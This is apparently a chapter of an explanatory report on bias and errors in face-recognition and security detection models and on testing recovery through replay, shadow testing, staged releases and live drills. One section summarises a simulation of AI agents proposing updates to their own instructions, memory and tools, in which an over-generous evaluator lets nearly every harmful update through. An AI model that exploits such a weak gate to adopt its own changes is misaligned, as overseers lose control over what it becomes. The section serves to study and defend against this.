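Rolling back to an earlier version works when the latest version introduced the fault. Unequal error rates usually predate the latest version, because vendors tend to train successive versions on much of the same data.

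Wilding and Boffey report that earlier versions of the police software performed worse and had similar problems with bias. After a 2021 update, the number of correct matches rose sevenfold in Home Office tests, but women still had more false positives than men. Going back to the previous version would have lost most of the correct matches without removing the bias.

A newer version of the software is more likely to help. Police were using Cognitec's version 5.5 when the company already sold 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*), but this is the vendor's own claim. The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia.

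The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale. At a lower threshold of 2010, searches for people in their twenties returned a false match 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for those over 41. At a higher threshold of 7727, the software found 95.3% of the Black men in the database but only 90.2% of the Black women. Replacing the model therefore won't be enough if police choose the wrong threshold, and the best range may differ for blurred pictures. Police were still waiting for the new software when the inspectorate reported.

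Engineers can check whether a rollback would help by running the current and previous versions on the same test cases and comparing the error rates for each group. If the gap between groups appeared only with the latest update, rolling back is a sensible first step.

### Choosing a remedy while a better model is on its way

Suppose a chain of shops uses face recognition to spot people on a watch list. Each month, 10,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B who are not on the list walk in, along with 100 people from each group who are on it. These numbers are invented.

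| Result in a month | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people in group A wrongly matched | 10 (0.1%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Innocent people in group B wrongly matched | 50 (0.5%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Listed people missed | 10 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

Raising the threshold spares 48 innocent people from being wrongly matched but misses 30 more people who are on the list. An innocent person in group B is still five times as likely to be wrongly matched as one in group A, but the difference between the groups shrinks from 40 people to eight. This is a good trade if the people on the list are suspected of stealing toilet rolls. It might be a bad one if they were all wanted for murder and an officer discreetly checked each match.

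The chain could instead raise the threshold only for group B. But the software would then have to guess each customer's ethnicity, which would create new mistakes and might be unlawful discrimination.

The table compares a higher threshold with the other main remedies.

| Remedy | How soon it works | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the use | Immediately | Staff lose the true matches as well |
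| Raise the threshold | Within hours | The groups may still have different error rates, and the system misses more real threats |
| Require stronger evidence before acting | Days to weeks, with training | The system still produces false matches, and busy staff may skip the check |
| Collect data and retrain | Months or longer | People remain exposed to the old model in the meantime |

**Suspension** is the safest choice when a false match can seriously harm someone and the organisation doesn't know its error rates, as was the case at Rite Aid. An organisation that already has reliable error rates for each group may be able to continue at a stricter setting. British police kept using their software, and a Home Office spokesperson defended it as helping to put criminals behind bars. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey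 that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The campaign group Big Brother Watch also objects to continued use at settings known to be biased.

**A higher threshold** protects people only as long as it stays in place. Police can lower the threshold on live cameras without a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. An organisation can make this harder by requiring a written reason and the expected false-match rate for each group before anyone changes the setting.

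Stronger evidence for a match has to come from something other than the face. Software that searches millions of photographs returns people who look very much like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two pictures may make the same mistake as the software. Phone records or proof that the person was in another city would be a better check. Investigators usually have time for such checks, but shop guards usually don't. A shop could instead limit guards to watching a matched customer unless they see a theft.

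Police have relied mostly on training and oversight while they wait for the new model. The Home Office and the police chiefs told the regulator that they were providing extra training, reporting to oversight bodies and assessing the effect on equality, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Training may stop officers from acting on false matches, but it doesn't reduce how many the software produces.

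Retraining addresses the cause of these errors if the training data was unrepresentative. The new examples should come from where the system is used and include what it ordinarily encounters there, such as dim lighting or invoices in Polish. The team should keep some of them out of training to measure the error rate for each group. A larger dataset does not help if it has the same gaps. Collecting more face images also affects people's privacy, so the team needs their consent or another legal basis.

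### The dispute over bias at Kenwood

A false gun alert led armed police to search Taki Allen, who is Black. Maryland's inspector general for education then received complaints that the software targeted students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. The inspector general concluded that it "did not show any bias". According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general reasoned that the software analyses a moving object and doesn't factor in anyone's race or gender. The investigators also found that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to his bag of crisps.

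Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees. He told WMAR-2 News that he believes the software would flag a Black person in a situation where it would ignore a white woman. He also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. Findings about the software can't settle that question, because it concerns a person's decision.

The inspector general's reasoning makes deliberate use of race unlikely, but it doesn't show that error rates are equal across racial groups. A model can make more mistakes with one group without receiving any information about race, for example if a dark object is harder to detect against dark skin in poor light. No published evidence shows that this happened at Kenwood. A single false alert can't prove bias, because the software might have flagged a white student holding the same object at the same angle.

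The district could test the software by dividing the number of false alerts for each group by the number of times people from that group pass the cameras. Each group's share of false alerts would be misleading on its own. If Black students account for 60% of false alerts and 60% of passes, the rates are equal, but if they account for only 40% of passes, each pass by a Black student is 2.25 times as likely to cause a false alert as a pass by anyone else. The district has had thousands of alerts since 2023, so it may have enough cases for a useful comparison if it has kept the images.

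A staged test would help to separate the effect of skin colour from other causes of error. Volunteers with different skin tones could hold the same phone, crisp packet or clarinet in the same positions, in front of the same cameras and in the same light. Testers would need to repeat the test in daylight and after dark.

To examine the human decisions, the district would have to break down its records of forwarded, cancelled and reported alerts by group. An independent auditor could label the images and publish only the totals, so that neither the school nor the police would need a new record of each student's ethnicity.

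## How can recovery be tested before it is needed?

Many of the failures described so far were discovered only after a change had reached customers. Organisations can look for such failures earlier, first by testing with old data and finally by causing a harmless fault on the live system. The table lists five kinds of test in the order an organisation would run them on a new model, rule or data file.

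| Test | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Known attacks that the new version would let through | Attacks that nobody has recognised yet; crashes in the live program |
| Known-harmless items | False positives on common programs, certificates and messages | False positives on rare or in-house items |
| Silent running | A jump in the number of items the new version would block today | Harm that follows from a block |
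| Staged release | Crashes and complaints on the first machines | Rare or slow faults, and faults on machines unlike the first ones |
| Live exercise | Whether people can find a mistake and undo it | Faults that nobody thought of rehearsing |

### Replay on past data

In a replay, engineers run the new version on past events and compare its verdicts with what they have since learned about those events. As in the malware studies described earlier, the test events must be newer than the events the model was trained on.

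Meta uses replay to test the health checks that automatically decide whether a software release may continue. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies a proposed check to 30 days of minute-by-minute measurements. Before the check goes live, the engineer sees how many past incidents it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. A security team could test a detection rule the same way.

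As described earlier, a more accurate model can still miss attacks that the old one caught. Engineers can measure this by counting negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Positive flips are the reverse. Together they determine the change in accuracy:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose a team tests two candidate models on 10,000 malicious files. The first corrects 200 of the old model's mistakes and makes 100 new ones. The second corrects 600 and makes 500. Both raise accuracy by one percentage point, but the second would let in five times as many of the files that the old model stopped.

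*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* measured negative flips in detectors trained in steps on new data. After an update, the new detector missed up to 3–6% of the malware the old one had caught. A training method that penalises changes to correct verdicts reduced this by up to half. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easily obtained signals that would identify such flips in language models and found none that works everywhere. A team therefore needs to compare the old and new verdicts on individual cases whose correct answers it knows.

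### Checking known-harmless items

Before a release, a vendor can also run the new detection on a large collection of things it should never block, such as Windows system files, popular programs and ordinary invoices. The collection should include root certificates. Defender wrongly quarantined two from DigiCert, and a later update restored them, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026). Running the complete product on an ordinary Windows installation would probably have exposed the mistake before customers received the faulty update.

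If a new rule flags none of 300,000 harmless files, its false-positive rate on similar files is probably below 1 in 100,000. At 10 million events a day, that rate could still produce up to 100 false alarms daily. The vendor should stop any release that flags a critical item, whatever the overall rate, because losing a root certificate can do more damage than losing 100 obscure programs.

No collection contains every company's in-house software, so customers need a small collection of their own. Past success is also weak evidence that a new file will work when it uses a part of the program that earlier files did not, as in the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the company said afterwards it would also fuzz test its updates. Fuzz testing feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether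 any crash it.

### A simulation of over-optimistic testing

If the person or program scoring a replay test scores new versions too highly, harmful updates can pass. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) simulated this problem for AI agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools.

Each simulated campaign contained ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a beneficial update raised the agent's true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. A simple rule adopted an update if the evaluator's results showed, with high confidence, an improvement of at least 0.05. Lonkar then made the evaluator overstate every improvement by a fixed amount.

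| Evaluator's overstatement | Apparent effect of a harmful update | Campaigns that adopted a harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 |

A harmful update starts to pass once the overstatement exceeds 0.15, which explains the jump in the last row. The three remaining campaigns probably contained no harmful updates, since the chance that all ten are beneficial is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Practically every harmful update therefore passed. Increasing the number of cases per test from 5,000 to 80,000 did not change the result.

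Lonkar's alternative rule compares the evaluator with a more trustworthy reference on a separate sample, then subtracts the estimated overstatement. It adopted no harmful updates in any of these settings. It rejected between a quarter and a half of the beneficial updates with 5,000 cases in each sample, but accepted all of them with 20,000. In a test where the separate sample was unrepresentative, the estimated overstatement was 0.05 when the real one was 0.25, and all 3,000 campaigns adopted a harmful update.

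The simulation used invented data and effects that Lonkar chose, and involved no real agent, so the result of 2,997 out of 3,000 doesn't measure how often real updates are harmful. But real evaluators can be too generous in the same way, for example when the test labels come from the old model's verdicts. A security team can guard against this by having people verify a random sample of test cases from current traffic. The team also needs fresh cases after a failed test, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test are partly fitting it to that test.

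### Silent running beside the live system

In silent running, also called shadow testing, the new version classifies live traffic but takes no action. If the old email filter quarantines 800 messages a day and the new one would quarantine 2,300, engineers can investigate before the new filter blocks any legitimate mail. They can save time by reviewing just the messages the two filters disagree on and a few they agree on, in case both are wrong.

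Disagreement between the old and new models doesn't by itself show that the new one is worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that after a sudden change in what the data means, a correct new model may disagree with the outdated one about almost everything. They look for a more specific warning sign, which is that the new model gives every case the same answer while the old model's answers still vary.

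Silent running misses some of the harm because nothing is actually blocked. It cannot show that quarantining a program would stop the nightly backups, or that the Undo button would fail. KL and colleagues add that a test system fed with copied traffic cannot fully match the live system's size, hardware and load. Silent running also takes time. A week is reasonable for a retrained model, but an urgent rule against a spreading attack might get only an hour.

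### How large should the first release group be?

If a fault affects a share *f* of all machines, the chance that a random group of *n* machines contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a fault that affects 1 machine in 1,000, this gives:

| Machines in the first group | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The calculation assumes that the first group resembles the rest. A fault that affects only computers set to Polish might not appear even among 3,000 machines in the vendor's London office. Vendors often start with employees or non-paying customers, who may use different programs from a hospital. A random selection of computers from each operating system version, language and type of customer is safer.

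It also assumes that somebody notices the fault. A crash is usually easy to notice, but a wrongly quarantined file can look like a successful detection. If only one affected user in ten reports the fault, the chance of hearing about it from a group of 3,000 machines falls to 26%. The vendor would need 30,000 machines to get back to 95%.

Some faults also take time to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) gives the example of a memory leak, where a program gradually uses up a device's memory. Some devices may crash within minutes and others only after hours, so a ten-minute first stage would miss many of the crashes.

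A single case may not stand out, either. Suppose 3 in 1,000 machines crash each day for unrelated reasons, and the update raises this to 4. A group of 3,000 would have about 12 crashes a day instead of 9, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the vendor would need about 55,000 machines with the update and as many without it. A small first group is therefore useful for finding new and obvious faults, but it is unlikely to reveal that an old fault has become slightly more common.

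KL and colleagues report that Meta compares updated machines with a control group still running the old version, so that a busy Monday is not mistaken for a fault. Meta skips some checks on its smallest groups because the results would be too erratic. Over one year, better checks and default settings cut the health checks' false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only 0.5% too low. These are Meta's own figures for software releases in general, but the improvement matters for security too, because every false alarm from a health check delays or withdraws a sound update.

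### When a staged release does more harm than good

Releasing a new model in stages keeps most users on the old one for longer, which is a drawback when the old one is already failing. Sadeghian and colleagues measured this effect on 13 data streams, including weather records and airline data, some with artificial changes. One policy retrained the model whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. A second policy also tried out each new model, first on 20% of cases and then on all of them, and went back to the old model if the new one did worse.

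Adding the trial worsened the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams and improved it on one. On some streams, the policy rejected more than 50 models per run, many of which would have helped. However, this comparison penalized retraining no more than a single wrong prediction, so frequent retraining was bound to look good. When the penalty for retraining was much higher, a fuller system with trials, alerts and limits on retraining beat three simpler policies on four streams.

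The researchers also tested an automatic check for damaged input data, which caught 99.9% of blatantly corrupted records but only 0.5% of subtly corrupted ones. A feed that suddenly reports every domain as "0 days old" would resemble the blatant kind, but one that makes every domain look slightly younger might go undetected.

None of the streams came from a security system, and the scoring treated all wrong predictions as equally bad, so the experiment isn't a reason to skip staging for a rule file that could crash eight million computers. A reasonable compromise is to check for crashes and jumps in blocking during a short first stage, then continue the rollout without waiting long for proof of accuracy if the old model is clearly out of date.

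### Exercises on live systems

Software companies have long caused small failures on purpose to see whether their systems recover, a practice called chaos engineering. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (2014) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly crashes live servers, and the GameDay, an exercise in which engineers inject faults on a planned day and under full control. The GameDay is better suited to testing security recovery because people have to be ready to stop the test.

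Research on fault injection mostly concerns general software, and measured studies of security tools seem to be rare. *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a literature review, lists among its sources an article on security-focused experiments by the monitoring company Datadog. The repair system GuardedAct was also tested on an ordinary application. Its rollbacks succeeded 90% of the time, which Cai and colleagues attribute to trying them in a simulation first. The simulation took an average of 8.2 seconds per repair, which is short enough for most actions. However, it tests only the software, while the drill below also tests the people.

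### A false-positive drill, step by step

Suppose a company uses Defender on 2,000 computers. The organiser of the recovery test writes a small, harmless program that only records the time in a file every minute.

1. The organiser installs the program on 40 computers, including a laptop that often leaves the office. They keep a spare copy, its hash and a list of the computers where Defender cannot quarantine them.
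2. At a time the analysts don't know, the organiser adds the hash to the company's own block list. Defender quarantines the program, and the clock starts at the first quarantine.
3. The organiser notes when an analyst first treats the alerts as a possible mistake. If nobody has done so after four hours, a volunteer user phones the help desk.
4. An analyst confirms that the program is harmless and overrides the verdict.
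5. The analysts find and remove the block, then release every copy. The organiser installs the program on a 41st computer to check that the blocking has stopped.
6. The organiser checks all 40 computers directly, without relying on the security console, to see whether the program is recording the time again. They check once more after the next scan.
7. On another day, the team repeats the drill without its usual login or console. The analysts have to use emergency accounts, prepared commands and a printed list of phone numbers.

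Editing the company's own block list can't fix a real mistake by the vendor, so the drill should also have analysts prepare a report to Microsoft, stopping just before sending it, to find any problems that would prevent a submission. In November 2026, a software developer posting in the forum thread *Official route to request Defender detection review* described getting stuck at this step. The submission portal required a sample of the file, but Defender had locked the samples in quarantine and nobody had recorded their hashes.

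These invented results show how to read the outcome. The times are minutes after the first quarantine.

| Step completed | Normal drill | Without the usual console |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst suspects a mistake | 35 | 50 |
| Analyst overrides the verdict | 55 | 140 |
| Analysts release the last copy | 110 | 420 |
| Organiser confirms that the program works | 130 | 450 |

Without the console, the time between the override and the last release grew from 55 to 280 minutes. Before spending money on faster alerts, this company should prepare a script that releases a file on many computers at once.

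The results also replace the assumed reversal time in the cost rule for automatic action. The earlier example assumed a reversal in half an hour, which made isolating a computer worthwhile when the chance of a real threat was above 1.2%. That threshold would rise to about 4% if reversal took 110 minutes, and to about 15% if it took seven hours.

### Variants for harder failures

The organiser can simulate drift by sending a new style of harmless invoice to test mailboxes, increasing its share of their mail from 1% to 10% over several weeks. The drill tests whether the drift indicators raise an alarm before a user complains, and whether the named engineer applies the interim setting.

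To test recovery from an unfamiliar attack, the organiser runs a harmless imitation that the current detector misses on a few test machines. The imitation might create a dummy account and a rule that forwards test emails to another company mailbox. Eighteen days later, the organiser gives the analysts a detection for it. They then have to use their stored records to find every copy of the imitation, as well as the account and the forwarding rule.

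The team should also test slightly altered versions of known attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes how an updated model may still catch the original attack but miss an altered version that the old model would have stopped.

To rehearse for error rates that differ by language, the organiser can block 20 harmless invoices in English and 20 similar ones in Polish, then compare how long it takes to restore each group. The test may show that nobody on the night shift can read a complaint in Polish, but 20 invoices per language are far too few to measure the filter's error rates.

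### Safety limits

*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025) recommends limiting how far an experiment's effects can spread and making experiments more complex only gradually. It cites advice to begin on test systems and move to live ones later. For a security drill, sensible limits include:

- The organiser uses only items made for the drill, and never real malware or a program that staff need.
- Payroll, medical and safety equipment stays out of the drill.
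- Real detections stay on, and analysts treat every alert as genuine until the organiser confirms that it belongs to the drill.
- The planted block expires automatically after eight hours.
- One named person can end the drill at any time, and does so if a real incident begins.

The analysts' managers and the help desk's supervisor should know exactly when a test will happen, but the analysts shouldn't. Otherwise, they will notice the AI's mistake unrealistically fast. A school needs stricter limits. It can replay a recorded false alert on a separate copy of the gun-detection system, with police dispatchers who have agreed to take part. Nobody should carry a replica gun past a live camera to test the system.

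The step that ends the drill can also fail, just as a real recovery step can. Cloudflare's kill switch caused an outage the first time engineers used it on a particular type of rule, so the team should try the step on one computer before using it on 40.

### What to measure

The table defines five measures and gives values from incidents in 2025 and 2026 where the companies' accounts allow it.

| Measure | Definition | Published value |
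|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the first wrong action until someone responsible treats it as a fault | 3 minutes in Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 |
| Time to reverse | From the first wrong action until the last affected item is released | About 7½ days for the Exchange Online quarantines of February 2026 |
| Share fully restored | Items confirmed to work, divided by all items wrongly affected | About 73% of address blocks after 2 hours 24 minutes in Cloudflare's outage of February 2026 |
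| Share blocked again | Released items that the system blocks again within a week, divided by all released items | No figure from Microsoft, although users reported new quarantines in February 2026 |
| Threats admitted during recovery | Real attacks that got in because of an exception, a rollback or a disabled control | No figure from Cloudflare, which said only that weaker spam detection in November 2025 had no critical effect |

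These values are not directly comparable, because the incidents differed greatly and each company chose its own start and end points. The Cloudflare outages also began with faults in configuration or software, not with a model's wrong verdict. A company can compare its own drills more fairly if it defines the start and end points the same way each time.

The share restored can be misleading if it includes computers that never failed. The 99% that CrowdStrike reported ten days after its 2024 failure covers all Windows installations, including those on computers that never crashed. It looks like a full recovery because the number of installations online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, but a larger share of the affected computers could still have been broken. If a tenth of a company's computers had crashed and a tenth of those were still broken, 99% of all its computers would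 be working but only 90% of the affected ones. The drill avoids this problem because the organiser has a list of the 40 computers to check.

Threats admitted during a recovery are the hardest to count, because the system has already failed to stop them. After a real recovery, the team can get at least a partial count by re-scanning what arrived during it. In a drill, the team can send a few harmless imitation attacks during the recovery and count how many get through. If three out of ten do, the team has restored users' access partly by weakening its defenses, and a shorter time to reverse would not be an improvement.
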